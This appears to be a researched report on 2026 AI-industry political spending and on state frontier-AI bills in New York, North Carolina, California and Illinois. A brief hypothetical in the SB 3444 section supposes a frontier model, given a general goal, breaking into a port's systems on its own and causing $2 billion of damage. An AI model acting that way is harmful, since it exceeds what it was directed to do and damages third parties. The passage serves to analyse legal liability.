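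Lapowsky reported that Leading the Future's leaders had criticized the RAISE Act as uninformed and bureaucratic and had said that such state laws would help China overtake the United States in AI. Bores had written the act, and his candidacy gave them a chance to punish him publicly. Molly White, a researcher who criticizes the technology industry, said in WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that one junior member of Congress would probably have little influence over federal AI law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

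Adam Billen of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, saw the same plan in the order of the advertisements. He said Leading the Future used the first to tell politicians that regulating AI would anger it, and the second to show them how dangerous its anger could be. Billen supports the kind of law Bores wrote, but his explanation fits the network's choices well. A group that only wanted a friendlier representative for Manhattan would have had good reason to back one of Bores's opponents, but Leading the Future put its money into attacking him.

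### What the advertisements said

The first advertisement, in December 2025, was about AI policy and claimed that the RAISE Act "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". This was a weak line of attack in New York, where polling cited by Transformer showed 84% support for the bill.

In January 2026 the network switched to immigration, with an advertisement attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose technology Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses in deportations. ICE raids were in the news nationwide, and ICE agents had recently shot and killed someone in Minnesota. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that immigration would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that the network would run whatever campaign was "most effective". He in effect conceded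 that Bores's record on AI would not turn enough Democrats against him.

Bores sent the super PAC a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of making false statements about his work, but the group stood by the advertisement, according to City & State (2026). Bores did work at Palantir, but current and former employees called the advertisement highly deceptive because the company had been much less involved in ICE's operations when he was there. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026) relayed their comments from Fast Company. One former employee added that viewers would not suspect that people with large interests in Palantir had helped pay for the advertisement. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's donors.

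### How much each side spent

Published totals for the race vary widely, mostly because they count different things. As of March 2026, the two main networks had spent only $2.55 million between them, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Most of the spending came in the last three months of the race.

Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent just over $8 million against Bores, according to federal records that Scripps News reviewed.

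The totals for Bores's supporters are harder to reconcile. Shortly before the vote, WUWM reported that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $15 million for and against him, a minimum based on the filings then available. It separately mentioned nearly $2 million from You Can Push Back, Chris Larsen's super PAC. Three days after the vote, Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The Verge (2026) put the total for all the committees that supported him with technology money at $19.4 million.

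NDTV Profit reported in November that Public First alone spent $15 million supporting Bores. On these figures, the other $4.4 million came from allied committees such as You Can Push Back and Dream NYC.

The $15 million figure may be too high. By mid-2026 Public First's super PACs had reported $20.8 million in independent expenditures across all races, about three-quarters of it for Democrats. If $15 million went to Bores, that left only about $600,000 for all the other Democrats combined. NDTV Profit took its overall total for Public First from the group itself, so the $15 million may include staff, polling or other costs that do not count as independent expenditures.

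Super PACs bought the advertisements, so Fortune's description of the $27 million as money that two AI companies had spent is misleading. OpenAI denies giving to any super PAC, and Anthropic says its gifts cannot be used for elections. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one if the $19.4 million figure is accurate, and probably still by a wide margin if it is somewhat too high. That makes it odd to describe the race as AI money against one candidate.

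### The result

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the primary on 23 June 2026. He led Bores 39% to 35% when the Associated Press called the race, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10%. Nina Schwalbe and George Conway, a lawyer known for criticizing Trump, each finished in single digits. West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* gives Lasher 39.1% and Bores 34%.

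Lasher had once worked for Nadler, who endorsed him on 9 February. Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg also backed him, and Bloomberg provided much of the outside support for his campaign. Lasher presented himself as the most experienced candidate.

The size of the field also helped Lasher. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026) lists eight candidates and names Bores, Conway, Lasher and Schlossberg as the leaders in April. More than a quarter of the vote went to candidates other than Lasher and Bores, so Lasher could win with well under half. Nobody knows whom those voters would have chosen in a two-person race.

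Voters who wanted strict AI rules could also choose Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat went to another supporter of the RAISE Act. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

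The network also lost some goodwill among its donors because of the race. OpenAI employees objected strongly to Greg Brockman's role in the race. Ron Conway, whom NDTV Profit calls Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the group in October and said he would not donate again.

### Whether the money beat Bores or made him known

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The margin was small enough that the group's advertisements could have decided the race. They would have done so by persuading between 2% and 3% of voters to switch from Bores to Lasher. If they only led Bores's supporters to choose other candidates or stay home, they would have had to sway about twice as many.

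But the margin shows only that the attacks could have decided the race. Bloomberg's support, Nadler's endorsement or Lasher's longer experience could each have accounted for four or five points too. The more than $15 million in AI money spent supporting Bores may also have offset the $8 million spent attacking him. Negative advertisements may be more effective per dollar than positive ones, particularly when they link a Democrat to ICE, but no evidence from this race shows that they were.

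Other observers thought the fight had helped Bores. In May, Nguyen (2026) wrote that the feud between Anthropic and OpenAI had turned him from an obscure state legislator into "the poster child for AI safety regulation". On the eve of the vote, WUWM reported that the many advertisements, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile. Encode told Axios that he had been polling in single digits before the attacks. If that is right, he gained at least 25 points during the campaign against him.

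That rise is evidence that the attacks did not keep him out of contention, but it doesn't show that they caused his success. Encode wants politicians to believe that attacks over AI safety laws backfire. State legislators who enter crowded races early often start in single digits because few voters have heard of them. Over the same months, Bores was campaigning, reporters were writing about him, and his allies were spending far more to promote him than his opponents spent to attack him.

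The polls do not establish whether the advertising affected the result. In March, Public First showed Transformer a poll with Bores in the lead, while Leading the Future showed it one in which he was not leading. Each network had a reason to publish a poll that made its own advertisements look effective. An Emerson poll released on 21 May, which neither network produced, found Bores and Lasher nearly tied. Bores then lost by four or five points, but polls of House primaries are imprecise, and a gap of that size could reflect sampling error, late deciders or the last month of advertising.

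The two explanations are also compatible. By attacking Bores, Leading the Future gave Public First, which exists to oppose it, an obvious reason to spend heavily in his support. Without the attacks, he would have faced $8 million less in hostile advertising, but he would probably also have lost most of the $19 million in support and much of the national press coverage. The attacks may therefore have made him a serious candidate and still lost him votes at the end. This seems the most likely account, though the evidence that the attacks made him a serious candidate is much better than the evidence that they lost him votes.

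Better polling could separate the two effects. If the attacks themselves made Bores known, surveys taken after the first advertisements but before Public First's money arrived should show that more voters recognized his name and supported him. If the attacks hurt him, Democrats who had seen the Palantir advertisement should have liked him less than similar Democrats who had not. Surveys before and after 9 February could show how much of Lasher's support came from Nadler's endorsement.

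A randomized experiment would be more convincing. Either network could have withheld its mailers or text messages from a random group of voters and compared that group's support for Bores with everyone else's. This would still measure only the direct effect of the messages, and would miss the effect of the news coverage and donations that the attacks provoked, because those reached voters in both groups.

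## AI safety money and progressive candidates in North Carolina and California

Public First defended a candidate in New York whom the AI industry's main super PAC was attacking. It had already supported an incumbent in North Carolina against a progressive who was herself campaigning against the AI industry. The North Carolina race and Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress in San Francisco led parts of the left to treat AI safety money as another kind of industry money.

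### Foushee and Allam in North Carolina

North Carolina's 4th congressional district, around Durham, is so Democratic that the primary on 3 March 2026 mattered more than the general election. Representative Valerie Foushee faced Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner who had lost to her in 2022. Senator Bernie Sanders and Justice Democrats, a group that supports left-wing challengers, endorsed Allam. Foushee also had progressive support. Dayen (2026), who edits the American Prospect, a progressive magazine, noted that the Congressional Progressive Caucus had endorsed her.

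Allam supported Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium on new data centers and campaigned against one planned near the town of Apex. She called soaring electricity costs in areas with data centers "an AI tax on our power". Foushee did not support the Apex project either, but she thought local leaders should decide, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left With Help*. She also favored federal AI standards and had denounced attempts to preempt state AI laws. Their clearest difference on AI was therefore over data centers, whereas Public First focuses mainly on the companies that develop models.

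Until late February, Allam had much more outside support than Foushee. American Priorities, a new committee that opposes the pro-Israel lobby's spending in Democratic primaries, put about $600,000 into the race, and INDY Week counted another $506,000 from Justice Democrats and an allied group. Then Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, began buying advertisements for Foushee. It spent about $1.6 million in all, nearly three times what her own campaign had reported raising by 11 February. Article One, a committee whose donors were unknown, added $600,000.

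Foushee's position in the House explains why Jobs and Democracy preferred her to Allam better than the group's website does, which said it supported "Democrats who put people before Big Tech". She became one of three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI in December 2025, and Jobs and Democracy also spent $300,000 on advertisements for another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. A network that wants Congress to regulate AI developers has an obvious reason to help the people drafting the party's policy.

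Dayen thought this created "at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest", because Anthropic finances Public First. Even if its gifts did not pay for the advertisements, Anthropic was financing a network that helped legislators keep their seats, and the policy those legislators wrote would govern the company. The objection does not depend on whether Foushee changed her views in return, and nobody has produced evidence that she did.

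Allam made the spending a central issue. Her last advertisement called Anthropic "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran", referring to reports that the US military had used the company's Claude model there (The Intercept, 2026). The advertisement did not mention Anthropic's dispute with the administration over military uses of its technology. Nida for Congress' *NIDA ALLAM RALLIES WITH APEX ORGANIZERS TO SAY NO TO ‘AI TAX’* also pointed out that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later imprisoned for fraud, had invested at least $500 million in Anthropic and spent $1 million supporting Foushee in 2022.

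Foushee won by about 1,200 votes, 49.2% to 48.2% in the unofficial count (Particle News, *Valerie Foushee wins NC-4 Democratic rematch as Nida Allam concedes*). Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, later wrongly wrote that she had "sailed to primary victory". Allam could have asked for a recount but conceded, saying that "the AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress". Foushee replied that voters had rejected "baseless attacks from out-of-state groups", and listed regulating AI among her priorities.

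The margin was so small that the advertisements could have decided the race by moving about 600 voters from Allam to Foushee. Article One's $600,000 could also have decided it, as could Foushee's endorsements from North Carolina's governor and his predecessor. Allam came much closer than in 2022, when she lost by nine points after pro-Israel and cryptocurrency committees spent $3 million to help Foushee. The candidates also disagreed about Israel and how far to curb Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Michigan Public's *Nida Allam concedes to Valerie Foushee in closely-watched primary for N.C. House* (2026). The result is therefore poor evidence of what Durham's Democrats think about AI.

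Progressives elsewhere copied Allam's approach. *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* (Weigel, 2026) compared it with their campaign against the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), whose support has become a liability in Democratic primaries. Progressives tell voters what to think of a group before it attacks, then point out who paid for the attack. Denae Ávila-Dickson, president of the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, told Weigel that whoever wants to build a local data center will spend $2 million on a politician who would allow it.

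This doesn't describe the Foushee race well, because nobody knew which company would use the Apex data center, and the candidate who received the help did not support building it. But a voter who sees an advertisement from a committee with ties to an AI company is unlikely to ask whether the company wants more regulation or less. Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, told NOTUS that AI money was still unlikely to become as toxic among Democrats as AIPAC's.

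The left also objected to Public First's spending on Republicans. Its Republican arm spent roughly $250,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, according to Axios. Ricketts faced a close race against Dan Osborn, an independent. Because the network needs votes from both parties, it will sometimes help politicians whom progressives are trying to remove.

### Wiener's campaign in San Francisco

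Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up after almost four decades. He had two main opponents to his left. Saikat Chakrabarti, who made millions in technology, spent more than $8 million on his own campaign. Connie Chan, who chairs the budget committee of the city's Board of Supervisors, had strong union support but polled poorly until Pelosi endorsed her in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the battle for Pelosi's seat ignited a bitter San Francisco Democratic* (2026).

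In the June primary, Wiener won nearly 41% of the vote, Chan nearly 30% and Chakrabarti 18%. California sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party, so Wiener and Chan faced each other again in November. Chakrabarti supported Chan after the primary. Gazetteer SF's *Saikat Chakrabarti is still pumping money into SF’s left* (2026) reported that he spent $1.4 million over the summer on her campaign and others around the country.

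Public First Action put another $3 million behind Wiener in October, according to a Punchbowl News report cited in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). Despite the headline, this was independent spending, not a gift to his campaign. Three days after Zhou's article, *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026) reported that Wiener also led Chan by $3 million in money raised separately from donors to his own campaign.

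Public First's choice in California is much easier to explain than its choice in North Carolina. Wiener had written the country's first law on frontier AI developers, and supporting him showed other legislators that they could expect help if they wrote similar laws.

Much of the left's case against Wiener had little to do with AI safety. 48 Hills' *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026) called him "a corporate Democrat" backed by the technology and real-estate industries. The Intercept's *Establishment Dems Stave Off the Left in Key California Congressional Primaries* (2026) presented the June result as a defeat for candidates who had criticized their opponents' positions on Israel. Wiener and Chan said they agreed on many issues, and they disagreed most clearly about housing.

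The Phoenix Project, a local group that campaigns against wealthy donors' influence in the city, focused on Wiener's donors. Its paper *The Astroturf Network's Choice* argued that donations from technology executives were hurting him, and cited a University of Southern California poll in which half of California's voters supported a moratorium on data centers. The poll shows that the industry is unpopular, but not that voters blamed Wiener for his donors.

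Wiener's campaign built a chatbot on Anthropic's technology that impersonated Chan and refused every idea users suggested. Chan's spokesperson, Ian Krager, said the chatbot removed any doubt that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI", according to Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic*.

"Big AI" is far too broad a label, since OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had all fought SB 1047. The charge makes more sense against Anthropic alone, which endorsed SB 53 and finances Public First. But Wiener introduced SB 1047 two years before Anthropic's first gift, and the bill initially went further than the company wanted.

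Wiener won, leading Chan 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. When she conceded, Chan expected the gap to narrow. Wiener had also beaten her by about 11 points in June, so there is little sign that the October money changed the outcome. But summer polls had put her within five points, so the money may have mattered more than the June comparison suggests.

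### The data center moratorium bill

Later in March, after Foushee's victory, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York released the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would ban data center construction nationwide until Congress passed legislation to ensure that AI is "safe and effective", redistribute the economic gains from it, and stop it from raising electricity or utility prices. The bill also included broad export controls meant to keep AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules.

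Sanders had become one of the few members of Congress to talk at length about human extinction. In February he had visited Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Several AI safety advocates nonetheless thought his bill was badly designed.

In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim criticized the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective". That is a serious flaw, because those words would determine when construction could resume. A future Congress could declare a weak testing law sufficient, or keep the ban indefinitely by insisting that no law was good enough. Hashim also called the export controls a stopgap and objected that the bill had nothing on how to reach an international treaty. He quoted Nat Purser, who called the bill a "progressive policy grab bag" that applied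 one unwieldy solution to many distinct problems.

Purser's criticism is easiest to see if Congress meets only some of the conditions for lifting the ban. If it passed excellent safety rules but electricity prices kept rising, the ban would stay. Yet companies could keep training dangerous models in their existing data centers. A construction ban limits how fast computing power grows, which may slow AI development, but it is an imprecise way to control what any particular model can do.

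Hashim thought the bill had virtually no chance of becoming law. Its sponsors probably didn't expect it to pass and meant it to send a message, so it didn't need precise definitions. He was more worried by the launch, where Sanders talked at length about existential risk while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. Hashim expected her to succeed Sanders as the leader of left-wing populism, and wondered whether the movement would still be concerned about catastrophe under her.

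The idea of a moratorium spread quickly among Democrats. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed a national one in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul announced one for New York in July. Weigel also reported resistance from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which warned that such bans "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs."

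The distrust was mutual. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people who had "far more committed views" about pausing it. The charge fits Public First fairly well, since Anthropic and employees of several AI companies help fund its network. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, or PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt development of more powerful systems.

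Some AI safety advocates share Shakir's suspicion. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that parts of the movement still regard certain AI companies as "good guys" even though all of them are in the same dangerous race. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

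### Whether to ally with AI populists

Alex McCoy, who supports an alliance and organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organized constituencies that turn up will shape the result. If the AI safety movement has no constituency, "its concerns will be left out", he said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

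Catastrophic risk has not produced one so far. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lamented that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington. The poll is limited evidence because people can rank extinction below unemployment and still want the government to prevent it, but candidates campaign on what voters care about most.

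Voters care about data centers. MPR News (2026) reported a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their area. A Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin found that 70% thought the centers' costs outweighed their benefits.

An alliance can help only if the two groups' aims are also compatible. McCoy thinks they are, because he regards job losses, surveillance and data centers as "symptoms" of a few unaccountable executives gaining enormous power, which AI safety advocates should also fear. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, says advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination".

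This is the weakest part of the case. A pause on AI development could satisfy both groups, but a law that required strict tests of frontier models without limiting data center construction would please many AI safety advocates and do nothing for families with rising electricity bills.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks AI safety advocates would lose whenever such a choice arose. He argues that the alliance's leaders will give up the safety provisions first because environmental and labor groups have "bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies". Hashim agrees that people worried about catastrophe are "a very junior partner", and cites Ocasio-Cortez's speech as an early sign.

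In September 2025, Leicht also argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that useful AI policy has to change as the technology does, but that members of a movement feel betrayed if its leaders change its demand. In Leicht's account, people join a movement because of a vague idea and a specific demand, and they judge its success by whether that demand is met. A movement formed a few years ago might have demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, or special rules for any model trained with 10^25 computing operations. Leicht thought both demands were already unworkable.

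Other movements can change their demands because they can see whether they are making progress. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so a leader who wants to drop an outdated demand has no comparable evidence to cite. Leicht's argument is strong against technical demands such as computing thresholds. It is weaker against a general demand for a pause, though somebody would still have to decide which systems the pause covered.

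De Simone said PauseAI welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions. That reduces the danger that new members will replace the group's aims with their own, but it also commits the group to those solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said climate groups disagree about a lot but still cooperate because they all want to limit warming. She wasn't sure that striking screenwriters, opponents of data centers and researchers worried about superintelligence could agree on a similar goal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, doubted it, and said the two sides could not even agree on the facts about data centers' water use.

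Leicht also warned that a popular movement would risk associating respectable organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters". In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer disagreed with Leicht, arguing that organized politics gives angry people something better to do, and noted that decades of climate activism had not produced similar violence.

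By July 2026 Leicht had a more concrete complaint. He argued in *The Flood* that the alliance that had defeated the state-law moratorium was good at blocking bills but could not bargain, because its child-safety groups, unions and populists would never accept a deal that gave up state authority in return for federal rules on catastrophic risk. AI safety groups had just attacked a House bill that offered such a trade. Leicht liked the bill, so he had reason to see their opposition as a failure of the alliance, but the groups may have expected a better offer later.

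Hashim sees problems with both approaches. He thinks it is "optimistic, if not naive" to expect experts working quietly with officials to win strong rules in the current Congress, so populism may be the only way to get catastrophic risk onto the agenda. But a populist campaign requires a lasting coalition whose members care about both kinds of harm, and he considers that coalition shaky.

By Leicht's own account, Steve Bannon and other populists contributed far more than PauseAI did to the 99–1 vote against the moratorium in 2025. This supports McCoy's view that AI safety advocates need allies with voters behind them. Leicht replies that senators listened because the anger was genuine, and that they would have dismissed it if AI safety donors had organized it. That is a good argument against paying to create a popular movement, but a much weaker one against working with a movement that already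 exists.

Public First's primary spending has made such cooperation harder. A reader who writes about AI and left-wing politics commented under Hashim's article that progressives would distrust Anthropic "forever" after the Foushee race. He thought the company should have spent only enough to cancel out OpenAI's side and let voters choose the winners. Leicht would prefer many separate funds with different politics and donors. He wrote that a left-wing populist worried about extinction might welcome help making that case, but would want nothing to do with groups tied to the AI companies.

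## Company-backed safety bills in Illinois and California

OpenAI and Anthropic also supported state AI bills, and in early 2026 they backed rival ones in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over some of the worst disasters their models could cause. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for managing such risks and protecting children. By May both companies had endorsed another bill, SB 315, which became law in July and requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

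### What SB 3444 would have protected

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on 4 February 2026. The bill dealt only with "critical harm", which it defined much as New York's original RAISE Act had. The term covered cases in which a frontier model caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from conduct by the model that involved no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

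A developer would not have been liable for critical harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol summarized how the company tested its models, what results it would consider dangerous, how it reduced the risks and how it guarded unreleased models against theft. The company had to follow this protocol before releasing the model. The transparency report, published on release, summarized the test results and what the company had done about them. The company could redact trade secrets from both documents.

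Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was only negligent would have kept its protection.

The publication conditions were also easy to meet. The bill set no minimum standard for the tests or the safeguards. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee material differences from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also comply by following another state's similar framework, so a company that already obeyed California's SB 53 might have gained protection in Illinois without changing anything.

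A developer with a suitable protocol could also agree to follow the European Union's safety rules for AI models or let a federal agency test its models. OpenAI (2025) had asked California for much the same concession while legislators were negotiating SB 53, but as another way to satisfy the state's disclosure rules. In Illinois, the same arrangements would have helped protect the company from lawsuits.

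### A $2 billion attack as an example

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model in an attack that causes $2 billion of damage to a port. Without SB 3444, the port's owners could sue the criminal, who almost certainly couldn't pay. They could also sue the developer for negligence, arguing that reasonable safeguards would have stopped the model from helping. They might lose, because the developer would argue that the criminal caused the damage. But the risk of a lawsuit gives developers a financial reason to be careful.

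Under SB 3444, the outcome would have depended on how the criminal used the model. If he asked it to write malicious software and then carried out the attack himself, the damage would not have counted as critical harm, because he used none of the listed weapons and a person directed the attack. The owners could have sued the developer as before.

If the criminal had instead given the model a general goal and it had broken into the port's systems on its own, the damage would probably have counted under SB 3444. The developer would then not have been liable if it had met the bill's conditions and had not been reckless. The same would have been true if the model had helped him make a chemical weapon, however closely he supervised it. The owners could still have sued him, and perhaps a business that had carelessly given him access to the model, because the bill protected only companies that had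 trained a frontier model themselves.

Because of the bill's damage threshold, a careless company could have been better off legally after a worse disaster. If the model's attack had caused $900 million of damage and few casualties, the harm would have been too small to qualify, and the owners could have sued the developer for negligence. The developer's protection would have begun at $1 billion.

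### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported SB 3444's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The company also hoped state laws would inform a national framework. Neither reason explains why a negligent developer should not have to pay for the damage it causes.

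Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since the bill covered only critical harm and excluded harm caused intentionally or recklessly. It would have protected Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so opposing it was not in Anthropic's narrow legal interest, though the company had a reputation for safety to maintain and was promoting a different bill.

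Liability scholars also criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that when companies do something highly dangerous, the law typically holds them responsible whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, said that companies would get "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

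The Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored California's SB 53, supported Anthropic's preferred bill, SB 3261, from the beginning. The bill would have required developers to report serious incidents to the state and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, physical injury or severe emotional distress. SB 3444 had no rules on child safety.

In May OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on its global affairs team, told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She also said the company had been "silent" on liability, which some people had taken as an endorsement.

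This explanation is hard to accept. SB 3444 required developers to publish the two documents only if they wanted protection from lawsuits. Without that protection, the bill would have given them no legal reason to publish, so OpenAI could hardly have supported its transparency rules while having no view on liability. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

By then OpenAI had little to lose by disowning SB 3444, because experts had told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. It never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, its last deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

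### What SB 315 requires

SB 315 resembles SB 53 and follows New York's amended RAISE Act even more closely. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds, incident-reporting deadlines and maximum fines as the New York law. It too requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

The main difference is that Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Neither California nor New York required this in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

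The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. It can see complete versions of the documents the developer publishes, along with anything else it reasonably needs. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and may forbid copying.

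The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any important failures and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted copy, which will make it harder for the state to judge the quality of the auditor's work.

These audits could expose a company that claimed to have run tests it had skipped. But the auditor checks only whether the company followed the law's disclosure rules and its own framework, so an audit will not establish that the company's models are safe. Illinois, like California, sets no minimum level of safety for that framework, so a company with weak commitments could pass every audit. A company could also decide to skip its first audit and pay up to $1 million, although this would be public and would probably damage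 its reputation.

Unlike New York's law, the Illinois law protects employees who report dangers. Large developers must let employees responsible for managing these risks raise concerns anonymously, and must send them monthly updates on any investigation. A developer may follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois law only if the standard requires audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. Legislators also barred Illinois cities from regulating frontier models.

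SB 315 takes nearly the opposite approach to liability from SB 3444. Victims cannot sue a company for violating the new law, but they keep every right they had under existing law. In the port example, the owners could still sue the developer for negligence whether the criminal or the model carried out the attack. A critical audit report might help them show that the developer was careless, while a favourable one might help the developer defend itself.

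### How SB 315 passed

Legislators held two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills and negotiated privately with companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both hired lobbyists in Springfield. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reported that Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, had first sponsored a version with rules on children's use of chatbots. She switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks.

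Anthropic supported both SB 315 and the stricter version, which was still pending in the House. Dropping the rules on children therefore probably suited OpenAI better than Anthropic. It also narrowed SB 315 to catastrophic risk, so the bill offered less to child-safety groups.

Most of the remaining resistance came from trade groups. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the audit requirement "critically flawed" and said that neither companies nor auditors could interpret terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight". The enacted law does not contain the first phrase, but it uses the second without defining it, and auditors may well disagree about how much supervision is meaningful.

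TechNet made a stronger objection, arguing that Illinois would force private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without any national standards or certification for auditors. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI safety has no long-established auditing standards comparable to those for financial accounts. The later start date gives companies and auditors some time to develop them.

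Another industry advocate told Capitol News Illinois that young companies would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists. That is a weak objection to the audits, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. He also complained that Illinois was departing from a framework that three states were supposed to follow in the first year of frontier AI laws. This was true, but a company can undergo an audit in Illinois and still comply with the other two states' laws.

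Senate Republicans also had doubts about the audits, and their leader, John Curran, questioned whether the rules were clear enough. Legislators amended the bill at the request of Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The amendments moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, required large developers to register and pay fees, and clarified that the law created no new civil liability. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill and that the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

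OpenAI's support was probably important. New York's legislators had dropped a similar audit requirement from an early version of the RAISE Act after the industry objected. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that the technology lobby also fought hard in Illinois, but without OpenAI and Anthropic. A trade group has a harder time claiming that a law is unworkable when two of the companies the law would regulate most heavily have endorsed it.

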